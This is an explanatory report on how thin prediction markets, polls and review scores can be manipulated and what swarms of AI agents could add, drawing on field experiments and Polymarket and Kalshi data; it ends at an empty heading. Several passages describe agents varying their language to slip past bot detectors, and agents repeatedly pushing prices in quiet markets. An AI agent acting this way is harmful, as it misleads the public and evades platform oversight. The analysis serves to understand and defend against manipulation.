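# AI agents and the manipulation of thin markets, polls and ratings

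## What thin markets and public indicators are, and how agents can move them together

A public indicator is a published number that people read as evidence about the world, such as a market price, a poll result, a review score or a song's place on a chart. Someone who knows nothing about a candidate or a restaurant can learn from it, roughly, what other people know or want. Anyone who can move the number can therefore mislead its readers. People with money have done this, and so have the operators of bots, simple programs that click or post to a script. A newer way to do it is with AI agents, programs built on AI models that choose and take actions, such as trades or posts, towards a goal. One person could run thousands of them. How much agents add to existing manipulation depends on what the number is calculated from.

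### Why people read prices and counts as evidence

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. KQED's *What Can Prediction Markets Tell Us About the California Governor's Race?* gives the example of a contract that paid $1 if the candidate Becerra became governor and nothing if he did not, so a price of 70 cents meant a 70% chance. Traders who think the true chance is higher expect to profit by buying, and those who think it is lower expect to profit by selling, so the price settles between their estimates.

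The reason to believe such a price is that traders have money at stake. Richard Warr, a finance professor, told the reporter Breen that people predict more accurately when they have to back their predictions with cash (*Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*). Polls and review scores draw their credibility from the number of separate people behind them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) stress in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that averaged judgments can beat experts only if the judgments are independent.

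Prediction markets have a decent record. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest platforms, correctly favored Democrats to win both houses of Congress in November 2026, though Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) also lists misses, including a Democratic win in South Carolina. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found the markets no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the race. They did better near Election Day, when the polls were out of date.

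Newsrooms now routinely quote prediction market odds. CNN agreed in December 2025 to use Kalshi's data in its television and digital journalism, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025), and its commentators cite the odds in a segment called "The Odds" (Fortune, 2026). The New Republic's *The Media's Embrace of Prediction Markets Could Be a Devil's Bargain* reports that Kalshi also has deals with CNBC and Fox News, and Polymarket with Dow Jones and Substack. Campaigns quote the odds too. While running for governor of California, Eric Swalwell told a forum that his campaign was on top of "every poll, every predictive market", and posted a Kalshi chart to support the claim. Breen found no sign of manipulation in that case. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2026), influencers under contract with Kalshi and Polymarket cited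 market odds to support baseless claims of fraud in California's elections.

Some political professionals reject these markets. The Democratic strategist Steve Schale told Kennard (2026), in *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns*, that the traders are not "in any way representative" of the voters who decide elections. That is true, but a market price can forecast how people will vote even if the traders don't resemble the voters. To do so, the market needs enough money from people who disagree to make a wrong price expensive to maintain, and many markets don't have it.

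### A thin market and its price impact

A thin market is one with so little money waiting to trade that a small order moves the price a long way. The waiting money appears in the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. Here is an invented one, for a contract that pays $1:

| Offer | Price | Contracts waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 56 cents | 200 |
| Sell | 50 cents | 70 |
| Sell | 46 cents | 50 |
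| Sell | 42 cents | 100 |
| Buy | 38 cents | 120 |

Suppose the site publishes the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. The midpoint is 40 cents, so readers see a 40% chance. A trader then spends $100 buying every contract offered at 42 cents ($42), 46 cents ($23) and 50 cents ($35), 220 contracts in total. The lowest remaining offer to sell is now 56 cents, so the midpoint rises to 47 cents and readers see the candidate gain seven points, even though nothing has happened in the race.

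Price impact is how far the price moves per dollar or share traded. Here it is seven cents per $100, or about 0.03 cents per contract. Economists usually measure it with Kyle's lambda, the slope that links order size to price in Albert Kyle's 1985 model of trading. If the order book held a thousand times as many contracts at each price, the same $100 would not move the midpoint, and a seven-cent move would take $100,000.

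If the true chance is still 40%, the trader's 220 contracts are worth $88 on average, so moving the price seven points cost an expected $12 of the $100 spent. Selling early is harder, because a waiting buyer will take only 120 contracts, at 38 cents, and there is no buyer for the other 100. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, call this the unraveling problem, in which buying drives up the price the manipulator pays and selling drives it back down.

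Real order books can be as thin as the invented one. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) reported that $100 would have moved the price by five cents or more in 69% of Polymarket's congressional markets with under $10,000 of volume. Trading is thin partly because there are so many markets on narrow questions. Lang and Price (2026) reported in *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* that 58% of the congressional markets were about a margin of victory by the end of September, and that many of the more esoteric ones barely traded. Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 cases of stock manipulation from the US securities regulator's litigation releases of 1990 to 2001. Most were in small, illiquid markets, although the sample contains only manipulators whom the regulator pursued.

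How far an order moves a price depends on its size relative to the other money in the market. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market in which rule-following bettors, none run by an AI model, traded against a rich bettor with a biased view. At each step the price moved in proportion to net demand divided by total order volume. The rich bettor shifted the price in proportion to its share of the market's capital, and the distortion lasted longer when the other bettors learned slowly or copied the market price.

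### What extra accounts add

A market price is a money-weighted signal, which means that capital moves it. Votes, reviews, streams and survey answers produce count-based signals, which move with the number of accounts or actions. A crowd of agents therefore has very different influence on the two kinds of signal.

If a trader in the thicker market above divides $100,000 equally among a thousand AI agents, each with its own account, each agent has $100. The split adds no capital, so together the agents can buy exactly the contracts that the trader could have bought alone, and the price ends in the same place.

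Splitting a trade across many accounts can still be useful to the trader. It hides the source, because a platform or journalist looking for one large buyer finds a thousand small ones. It can also defeat position limits, which cap how much one trader may hold. According to Smart and colleagues, PredictIt, an older US platform, capped each trader at $3,500 per market as of 2025. A thousand accounts that the platform failed to link could together hold $3.5 million. For this reason, Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, argues that limits must apply to the combined holdings of linked accounts. The newer platforms allow some traders to hold positions worth millions of dollars, so a rich manipulator has less need to split trades there.

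Splitting a large purchase into many small ones may also change what other traders infer. They cannot tell whether a buyer knows something or is only pushing the price. In Aggarwal and Wu's model, this uncertainty makes manipulation profitable, because traders who look for information in prices and volumes buy after the manipulator does. A thousand small purchases could look like a thousand people reaching the same view, and any extra effect on the price would then come from the money of the traders who follow.

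All this assumes that one owner funds the agents. If the thousand agents belong to a thousand owners, each trades with its owner's money, so agents that all buy at once do add capital.

In a count, each account adds influence on its own. If a product has *n* honest ratings averaging *x*, adding *k* false ratings of *y* moves the average by *k*/(*n* + *k*) times (*y* − *x*). For example, adding twenty false five-star ratings to forty honest ones averaging 3.5 raises the score to 4.0.

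Fake accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* presents an index of what sellers charge to get a fake account past a platform's text-message check. Over the year to July 2025, the worldwide average was $0.12 for Amazon, $0.10 for X and $0.08 for Meta, so verifying twenty Amazon accounts would have cost $2.40. That is a minimum, because some verifications fail and a platform may still delete the accounts or ignore their ratings. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Prices also vary by country. A verification averaged $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification.

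These prices come from a real market that supplies accounts to scammers and ordinary bots. AI agents need the same accounts but could disguise them better. Platforms look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, and Schroeder and colleagues expect agents that vary their language and post at irregular hours to get past detectors that caught copy-and-paste bots.

### Three routes to a false number

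A manipulator can trade in the signal, feed it false information, or change the event or number it measures. The division goes back to 1992, when, according to Aggarwal and Wu, the economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale divided manipulation into trading alone, false reports, and actions that alter a firm's value.

Manipulating a market by trading alone should usually fail because of the unraveling problem, but Citigroup was an exception. In August 2004 it placed orders to sell 11 billion euros' worth of government bonds within two minutes, on a system whose rules required dealers to keep quoting prices. It bought back 4 billion euros' worth before many dealers stopped trading, and made 15 million euros. In a poll or rating, a manipulator casts votes or posts reviews instead of trading.

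Manipulating prices with false information takes less capital. Aggarwal and Wu cite Jonathan Lebed, a New Jersey teenager who made $800,000 by manipulating stocks eleven times through posts on Yahoo Finance message boards. Manipulators can also combine trading with false information. Those who manipulated China Venture Capital's shares coordinated purchases among their own accounts, gained control of the board and then issued false statements to the media. The share price rose from about 10 renminbi in December 1998 to 84 in February 2000, then fell back to 15 within a year. The manipulators in these cases were people with money, and they did not use AI agents.

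The remaining route is to influence how a prediction-market contract settles, instead of pushing the price in its own market. Every contract has a settlement source, the outside number or page that decides which side collects. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) concerns contracts on the price of an asset, where a trader takes a position in the contract and then trades the asset near settlement to push its price across the contract's threshold. This is profitable whenever the gain on the contract exceeds the cost of moving the asset. Bribing an athlete to change the result of a match is another way to influence settlement. Nechepurenko separates changing the event from interfering with the process that declares the result, because making a platform's price hard to push does not protect the match or the referee.

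### How agents come to act together

The simplest way is one operator's orders. A swarm, in this sense, is many AI agents with separate identities that pursue one objective together. Schroeder and colleagues, writing in the journal *Science* in January 2026, define a malicious AI swarm more narrowly, as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keeps persistent identities and memory;
- coordinates towards shared objectives while varying tone and content;
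- adapts in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses;
- works with minimal human oversight; and
- can operate across platforms.

Their article is a policy essay that warns of harms rather than measuring them. It is more about public opinion than prices, and its authors label the harms they describe "conditional claims". They also note that in the human-run Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The authors think AI removes the limits of cost and pace that held such operations back. That expectation is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that a swarm has moved any particular indicator.

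Agents with different owners can also fall into tacit collusion, in which rivals compete less without any agreement because each expects the others to punish a deviation. For this to happen, the agents must meet repeatedly and be able to observe and respond to one another's moves. For example, two trading agents might each learn not to undercut the other's quotes, even if they never exchange messages and neither owner instructs them to do so.

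Correlated behaviour requires neither a common plan nor a threat of punishment. Agents act alike because they share a model, data or a prompt. If a thousand people ask the same model to manage small betting accounts, and the model overreacts to a certain kind of headline, all thousand accounts may buy the same contract within a minute. From outside, this could look just like a swarm. Giving the owners different models might help, but forbidding the agents to communicate would not, because they were never communicating.

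### When manipulation pays

Nechepurenko, who runs a company research department in Dubai, writes the manipulator's condition as a sum. The model is theoretical and estimates no real costs, but it shows where agents could matter. In slightly rearranged form, manipulation pays when

N × Δq > K + X + D

N is the payoff if the event happens, and Δq is how much the manipulator raises the probability of collecting it. K is the direct cost, including accounts and bribes. X is the cost of making the trades, including their price impact, and D is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught times the punishment.

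A trader who holds contracts that pay $10,000 if they win, and who can raise the chance of winning from 40% to 55%, gains $1,500 on average. If accounts cost $200, trading costs $300, and there is a 5% chance of a $16,000 penalty, the average total cost is $1,300 and the scheme makes $200. If the chance of the penalty is 10%, the scheme loses $600 on average.

AI agents mainly reduce K, by replacing the people who would otherwise run the accounts. They don't change the price impact in X. They could raise or lower D, because using a thousand accounts gives an operator more cover but also leaves more traces for an investigator to link.

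A trader who pushes only the price leaves Δq at zero, so any profit must come from selling at the raised price. That requires buyers, and the five-line order book had none above 38 cents.

Some manipulators, though, care more about changing what people believe than about the payout. Levy (2026), in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers in the rough*, reports a worry that wealthy partisans "who don't care about losing money" could bid up a favoured candidate to sway opinion. Candidates could then use the odds to raise funds or win endorsements. Such a buyer would accept the expected $12 loss in the example to get a headline about a seven-point move.

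It is less clear whether the headline would change any votes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, raised this danger in its case against Kalshi, but an appeals court found too little concrete evidence to block the contracts at that stage. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist who studies these markets, told Breen that the risk is probably greatest early in a primary, when candidates are still competing to become a faction's leading option. There is less evidence that odds sway voters in two-candidate races, and some observers think high odds make a favourite's supporters complacent.

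Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, answers that in "a highly liquid market with strong traders" the price will quickly recover and the manipulator will lose money. But correcting the price in a thin market may earn a trader very little. In the five-line book, a trader who thinks a contract is worth 40 cents can restore the old midpoint by offering a hundred new contracts at 42 cents. The trader can expect to make $2, and only if somebody buys them all.

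## A field experiment that shifted prices in 817 prediction markets

A false price in a thin market could last a long time if correcting it earns a trader only a dollar or two. To measure how long, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, pushed prices up or down at random in 817 markets on a live website and recorded what happened as other people kept trading. The researchers placed these trades themselves, so the results show what people with small sums of money can do without AI agents.

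### How the experiment worked

The website was Manifold, where users write most of the questions. It had well over 2,000 markets in August 2024, when Polymarket had 504. People bet in Mana, a currency they could buy at 100 to the dollar and donate to charity at the same rate, but not turn back into dollars. Events that Manifold's traders priced near 40% had happened about 40% of the time, even though these may seem weak reasons to trade carefully. The traders also responded to money. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the donation rate to a tenth, the number of donations to the most popular fund rose more than a hundredfold in a week.

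Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In the first group, they bought "yes" shares until the price had risen by 5 percentage points. In the second, they bought "no" shares until it had fallen by 5 points. They made no trades in the control group. They excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and any that would have cost more than 200 Mana ($2) to move. They traded in 556 of the 817 markets in the final sample, so the trades cost at most about $1,100 altogether. They collected prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

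When researchers study real manipulation attempts, they don't know where the price would have gone without the suspicious trade. Randomly assigning hundreds of markets to groups solves this problem, because a large and lasting gap between the groups' average prices is then very unlikely to have any cause except the trades.

### How much of each shock survived

Immediately after the trades, the upward and downward groups were 10 points further apart than before. The gap then shrank, quickly at first and later very slowly.

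| Time since the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the shock remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days, all markets | 5.6 points | 56% |
| 60 days, unresolved markets only | 5.9 points | 59% |

Rasooly and Rozzi had expected much more of the shock to disappear in the first week. The last row excludes 46 markets that had already resolved, because a market's price goes to about 0% or 100% at resolution regardless of any earlier shock.

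The 60-day figures are the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for all markets runs from about 3 to 8 points, while the one-week result has a margin of error of less than one point either way. At 60 days, the downward group was only 1.2 points below the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among unresolved markets, however, the difference was 2.6 points and statistically significant.

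### Which markets resisted

The average market had attracted 27 traders by the time of the experiment. Prices recovered faster in busier markets. This comparison shows the share of the shock that disappeared within a week. A small *p*-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

| Feature of the market | Recovery with the feature | Recovery without it | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
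| Somebody had traded in the past 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Above-median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| Above-median number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| Above-median total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

Metaculus is a separate forecasting site, so when a question also appears there, traders can compare Manifold's price with a second estimate. All five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted, but only one is significant at the 5% level. The researchers also did not assign these features at random, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as how much people already know about the question.

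Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the price shock remained after a week.

### The follow-up with redeemable currency

People might correct prices more eagerly when they can keep the winnings. Manifold made this testable in September 2024, when it announced markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could redeem at about a dollar a unit. Rasooly and Rozzi traded in 110 of these markets from December 2024 to February 2025, this time without a control group. They moved each price by 4 points instead of 5 because they had already circulated the first results and worried that another run of 5-point moves would give them away.

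The average trade cost $15.72 and the largest $175. The gap between the groups fell from 8 points to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days, so 58% of the shock remained. Manifold then shut down the Sweepcash markets. The sample was small, so the true gap on day six could plausibly have been from 2 to 7.5 points.

Prices recovered somewhat faster in the Sweepcash markets than in the main experiment, but the Sweepcash markets were also more active. Among markets with a trade in the previous day, 43% of the shock disappeared with Sweepcash and 51% with Mana, so there is no sign that real money made traders better at correcting prices.

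### What it costs to move a price

Manifold has an automated market maker that will trade with anyone, so a buyer doesn't have to wait for a seller. The market maker is a program that holds reserves of yes and no shares, and its price depends on those reserves. Its pricing formula generalises the constant product rule and is identical to it for markets that open at 50%.

Suppose the program holds *y* yes shares and *n* no shares. The price of a yes share is *n*/(*n* + *y*), which rises as yes shares become scarce. A buyer who spends *x* units gives them to the program, which converts them into *x* yes shares and *x* no shares. (One of each always pays exactly one unit in total.) The program then hands over *q* yes shares, just enough to return the product of its reserves to the old value:

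(*y* + *x* − *q*)(*n* + *x*) = *yn*

With 100 shares of each kind, the product is 10,000 and the price is 50%. To make the price 55%, the no reserve has to be 0.55/0.45 times the yes reserve. Since the two must still multiply to 10,000, this means that

(100 + *x*)² = 10,000 × 0.55/0.45 ≈ 12,222

so *x* is about 10.55 units. The yes reserve falls to 90.45, and the buyer receives 100 + 10.55 − 90.45 = 20.1 shares. If the true probability is 50%, those shares are worth 10.05 units on average. The manipulator has moved the price by five points at an expected loss of about half a unit.

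The amount spent and the amount lost both grow in proportion to the reserves. With 1,000 shares of each kind, the same move takes 105.5 units, of which about 5 are lost on average. With 100,000, it takes about 10,550 and about 504 are lost. The loss also grows roughly with the square of the move. In the smallest of these markets, a ten-point push takes 22.5 units and 2.1 are lost, about four times the loss from a five-point push. A manipulator with a small budget can therefore nudge many prices more easily than push one a long way.

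A trader who knows that 50% is right can profit by buying "no" shares until the price returns there. In the market with 100 shares of each kind, this takes 9.55 units and yields 20.1 "no" shares, worth 10.05 units on average, for an expected profit of half a unit. The manipulator expects to lose the same amount, so a market that is cheap to manipulate is also hardly worth correcting. In the most expensive markets that Rasooly and Rozzi allowed themselves, a trader who reversed their push from 50% could have expected to make about ten cents, payable to charity. Reversing the average Sweepcash trade would have had an expected profit of about 60 cents if the market had started at 50% and that price was right.

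An order book has no such formula, so the cost of moving the price changes whenever people add or withdraw offers, as it did on Polymarket during the 2024 election campaign. A manipulator may find a gap in the book and move the price almost for free, or run into a large standing offer that makes the move expensive. A trader can also restore the midpoint of an order book just by posting a new offer, as in the five-line example earlier, whereas on Manifold the price moves back only if somebody commits money to a trade.

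### The argument that manipulation defeats itself

Before this experiment, many economists thought that manipulation of prediction markets would fail quickly. In a 2004 review that Rasooly and Rozzi quote, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz wrote that manipulation had little discernible effect on prices "except during a short transition phase". Some economists even argued that manipulators make prices more accurate.

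A manipulator's trades lose money on average because they are unrelated to how likely the event is, and better-informed traders win that money. Traders who expect manipulators therefore have more reason to research the question and bet more. Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted prediction markets, made this argument in the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, replying to a worry that coal and oil interests would distort a market on climate change. Hanson accepts that any particular purchase can push the price up, but claims that prices will be more accurate on average across all possible manipulators and their aims.

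Kyle's 1985 model shows where the extra accuracy would come from. Its simplest version has one informed trader, whose expected profit is σ*v*σ*u*/2, where σ*v* measures the uncertainty about the contract's value and σ*u* measures the amount of trading by people who know nothing about that value. If uninformed trading doubles, the informed trader bets twice as heavily and makes twice the profit. The heavier betting exactly cancels the added noise, so the price is as accurate as before. It becomes more accurate only if the larger profit leads someone to find out more.

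*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) extends a model of this kind to include a manipulator who wants the price near some target. If the other traders know which way the manipulator leans on average, they allow for it, and the lean doesn't affect the price. Uncertainty about the target acts like additional uninformed trading and can improve accuracy. The model assumes that traders don't mind risk, have unlimited budgets, pay nothing to trade, and know how strongly the manipulator wants to move the price.

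Hanson, Oprea and David Porter had tested the idea in a laboratory in 2006. They gave each trader part of the information about what an asset would pay, and offered some traders a bonus for a higher median price. The other traders adjusted for the upward pressure, and the manipulation failed.

Porter later helped to design a much harsher test. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) set up markets of eight traders, each with a weak clue about whether an asset would pay 100 or nothing. In most rounds of one treatment, they added a manipulator who held a third of all the money and whose trading losses cost nothing. The manipulator earned more when people watching the market made worse forecasts. Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had more cash. In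 the treatment with manipulators it was 0.02, so the price was practically useless to the forecasters. The traders knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which rounds. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each treatment and deliberately favoured the manipulator. Even so, their result shows that the chance to profit by correcting a price does not protect it when the attacker has enough money and doesn't care about losing it.

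### Bets at the racetrack and on the Iowa market

Two older field experiments seemed to support the more optimistic view. In one, reported in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) bet $500 and $1,000 on horses and cancelled the bets before the race. The odds moved visibly while the bets stood, but the net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. Some bettors apparently took the bets for inside information and others did not, and their reactions offset each other.

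At a racetrack, the odds depend on how much money people have staked on each horse, so cancelling a bet automatically removes its direct effect. Camerer found that, on balance, other bettors did not follow the false signal, but his experiment could not show whether they would have corrected the odds if the money had stayed in.

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, left their money in for longer. Over the last months of the 2000 presidential campaign, one of them made eleven planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all the money traded in these markets. Half of the average effect on prices was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve.

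Iowa ran two contracts on the same election, one on the popular vote winner and one on each party's share of that vote. When the researcher traded in only one, the price of the other hardly moved, which suggests that people did not believe there was news. When he traded in both at once, the effect on prices took about a day to wear off. That makes sense, because someone with real inside information would probably buy both.

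The effect of a large attack on the TradeSports exchange in October 2004 wore off even faster. A single trader sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. According to Rhode and Strumpf's analysis, the effect was no longer statistically detectable three minutes after the selling stopped. But the attack may have been a cheap way to get publicity, if that was the trader's aim. It cost only about $20,000, and newspapers covered it, including the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

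Rhode and Strumpf noted that all the markets they studied were large and thick. The Iowa presidential markets had about a thousand active investors and covered an election that pollsters were already tracking. The typical Manifold market had a few dozen traders and often no outside forecast. The eleven Iowa trades are a small sample, while Rasooly and Rozzi's 556 trades let them measure how the average effect faded over weeks.

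### Why the argument fails in thin markets

A manipulated price gets corrected only if someone who knows better notices it. People watch a presidential election market around the clock, but a market about one YouTube streamer may go a week without a knowledgeable visitor. More than half of the Manifold markets had no trades in the day before the experiment, and the false prices persisted most in those markets.

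The expected profit also has to be large enough to justify the trader's effort. On a stake of 9.55 units, the trader would gain half a unit on average, a return of about 5%, but could lose the whole stake. The trader may also have to wait months for the profit, because selling the shares early pushes the price the wrong way again. Ten cents would not pay for the time it takes to read the question, but in a market with 100,000 shares of each kind, the same percentage return comes to 504 units, which might pay for a few hours of research.

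Finally, the other traders must not treat the false price as information. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated this with traders who followed fixed rules and used no AI models. Even when they learned nothing from the price, eleven traders with very different opinions and limited funds undid only 40% of a five-point shock. None wanted to risk enough money to undo the rest. With 61 traders, the market undid 82%. When the eleven traders moved their beliefs 80% of the way towards the market price, they undid 16% of the shock, and when they adopted the market price completely, they undid none of it.

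This may be why a modest push works well. A jump from 50% to 55% looks like it could have come from a well-informed trader, whereas a fall from 54% to 10% without any news looks like a mistake or an attack. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large shocks would fade faster for this reason.

They also conjecture that deep markets may be vulnerable to manipulation. Moving the price five points in a market worth many millions takes so much money that other traders may assume the buyer knows something, and few of them can afford to bet enough to reverse the move. Nobody has tested this with random trades, which would be very expensive. The quick recovery on TradeSports is some evidence against the conjecture, although that attack was too crude to look like informed trading.

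### What AI agents could change

Agents would help a manipulator by watching many markets at once. An operator could have them search thousands of questions for those with no recent trades and no outside forecast, push each price by a few points, and push it again when it recovers. Splitting a purchase among many agents would not make it cheaper here, just as it would not on an order book. Rasooly and Rozzi made only one trade per market and think that repeated bets of varying size would be more effective. They also suggest that a manipulator might shift prices by leaving comments, which agents can write in any quantity.

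Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out that the more accurate the public believes market forecasts to be, the more reason wealthy partisans have to distort them. Widespread manipulation could also do harm by leading people to discount prices that nobody has manipulated. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that participants acting as managers made too little use of market prices when they suspected manipulation, even if there was none.

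Agents could also help correct prices, because they might make very small profits worth collecting. Suppose that one in fifty of a thousand small markets has a false price, and that correcting each one earns 60 cents on average. The total is $12, so checking all thousand is profitable only if each check costs less than 1.2 cents. No person would do it for that, but a cheap model might, if its owner is willing to leave the money in the contracts until they resolve.

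Bots that looked for mispriced contracts already did a large part of the trading on Manifold, yet three-quarters of the average shock survived the first week. A bot can easily detect that a price has jumped five points in a quiet market. To profit from reversing the jump, it also has to determine that no news caused it, which requires understanding the question. An AI agent could read the question and search for recent news. It would do better to form its own estimate before looking at the price.

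## Election odds on Polymarket and Kalshi

The Manifold markets were small, and most used play money. Polymarket and Kalshi handle far larger sums of real money, and newsrooms quote their election odds. In the 2024 presidential market, moving the odds by five points could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars early in the year and about $20 million by October, but in many markets on the 2026 congressional races, $100 was enough to move them that far.

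### Price impact in the 2024 presidential market

Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can reconstruct them. Tsang and Yang (2026) did this in *The Anatomy of Polymarket* for the presidential market from January 2024 until Fox News projected Donald Trump's victory in November. They then estimated Kyle's lambda for the contract that paid $1 if Trump won.

A probability has less room to move near 0% or 100% than near 50%, so they converted the price *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For every hour, they added up purchases minus sales. They then fitted a line through the previous 30 days of hourly data:

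change in log-odds = λ × net purchases in millions of dollars

Multiplying a small change in log-odds by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a price of 50%, gives the change in probability. Lambda reached 0.518 early in the sample, so at that price, net purchases of $1 million were associated with a rise of 0.25 × 0.518, or about 13 percentage points.

| Lambda | Effect of $1 million at a price of 50% | Net purchases needed to go from 50% to 55% |
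|---|---|---|
| 0.518, early peak | 13 points | $390,000 |
| 0.04, early autumn | 1 point | $5 million |
| 0.01, October | 0.25 points | $20 million |

The last column uses the same formula and assumes that large orders move the price as much per dollar as small ones. If the true chance stayed at 50% and a manipulator paid an average of about 52.5 cents per contract, the expected loss would be only about 5% of the sum, or under $20,000 at the early peak and nearly $1 million in October.

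These estimates measure how orders and prices moved together, which differs somewhat from the effect a manipulator's order would have had. When good news for Trump arrived, people bought his contracts while sellers raised their prices, and lambda was highest in periods of heavy news. Tsang and Yang also had to infer from each price change whether a buyer or a seller had started the trade. Both problems could make the market look easier to move than it was.

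Still, the fall in lambda is large and consistent with the growth in trading. Monthly volume in the Trump market rose from less than $1 million in January to $391 million in October. Lambda fell roughly tenfold once average daily volume stayed above about $1 million.

Contracts on the same election became liquid at different times. Trading in the Kamala Harris market was only $174,000 in June, before Joe Biden withdrew, but rose to $192 million in October. When Harris replaced Biden in July, buyers overwhelmed the thin order book. The prices of a "yes" and a "no" contract should add up to $1, but their total fluctuated widely for a while.

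### What happened when the large trader arrived

In October 2024, a French trader bet about $30 million on Trump through several accounts. Fortune (2024) listed four usernames, Fredi9999, PrincessCaro, Theo4 and Michie, and put the profit at about $40 million. Some observers suspected an influence campaign before the election, but according to *When Predictions Become News*, an essay on election markets, the trader had commissioned private polls and seems to have wanted to make money. The essay's author receives consulting income from an investor in Kalshi.

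Tsang and Yang found that net new money in Trump "yes" contracts rose from about $0.1 million a day at the end of September to almost $5 million on October 3. Money also flowed heavily into Harris contracts, and the 90-day rolling correlation between daily inflows on the two sides rose from 0.17 to 0.76. Tsang and Yang conclude that people who disagreed with the large trader, or saw a chance to profit, bet against him, which allowed the market to absorb his money without an extreme change in price.

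That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it. In October, the Trump market took in $176 million of net new money and the Harris market $106 million. The French trader's bets were only about a sixth of the Trump total. With the election a month away, money might have flowed to both candidates even if nobody had noticed him.

He could still have moved the price despite the low lambda. At values between 0.01 and 0.04, net purchases of $30 million would lift a price of 50% to somewhere between 57% and 77% if nobody traded against them. Tsang and Yang do not separate his effect on Trump's odds from the effects of other events that month. They also point out that lambda cannot show whether a buyer is informed or malicious. In this case, one rich person moved money through a handful of accounts, and outsiders had trouble telling whether he was informed or malicious.

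### Thousands of thin markets in the 2026 midterms

Many of the markets that the platforms opened for the 2026 congressional elections attracted little money. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research and advocacy group, examined 7,466 congressional election markets on Kalshi, Polymarket and Polymarket's separate US exchange, using data up to August 10.

| | 2024 elections | 2026 elections, to August 10 |
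|---|---|---|
| Congressional markets | 463 | 7,466 |
| Money bet | $92 million | $133 million |
| Average per market | about $200,000 | about $18,000 |
| Markets that asked who would win a race | 92% | 55% |

Most markets had less volume than the average. Fifty races accounted for 95% of the volume on Kalshi and 75% on Polymarket. On Polymarket, 87% of congressional markets had less than $10,000 of volume, and 80% had fewer than 100 wallets, the blockchain accounts people trade from. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's press release, *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), applies the 87% to markets with either little volume or few traders, but the full briefing applies it to volume alone. Only ten markets had reached 1,000 participants, about the size of an ordinary opinion poll. By contrast, Kalshi's market on the 2025 New York mayoral race had 10,840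 traders, according to Axios' *Hot off accurate Mamdani, Trump calls, prediction markets show surprising muscle* (2025).

The top 1% of Polymarket's 39,820 congressional bettors, about 400 wallets, accounted for 68% of the trading volume, while the bottom half accounted for 0.2%. Ten wallets made up 17% of the volume and had placed bets in 426 of the 470 races. Trading was even more concentrated in 2024, when the top 1% accounted for 83%.

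These figures are weaker evidence of control over prices than they may seem. The group counted both sides of each trade, so a wallet that posts offers to buy and to sell can build up a large volume without moving the price. Some volume may also be wash trading, in which a trader deals with itself or a partner to make a market look busy. However, one person can own several wallets, so the true concentration may be higher.

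August was also early in the betting, since bettors had placed only 8% of the eventual 2024 total by the same point that year. The group projected that the 2026 total could reach $1.6 billion. Betting also surged late before the state and local elections of November 2025, which drew more than $400 million in their final week, according to *Inside the Markets Aggregating Political Reality*.

Prices in the leading races had probably become much harder to move by election day. The late money is less likely to have reached the thousands of narrow questions, many of which Lang and Price reported were still barely trading at the end of September. The platforms' success in picking the winner of each house of Congress doesn't show that prices in the narrow markets were accurate, because the contracts on control of Congress attract heavy trading. A market on one district's turnout could have had a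 false price for weeks without affecting those contracts.

### Kalshi's nine seconds

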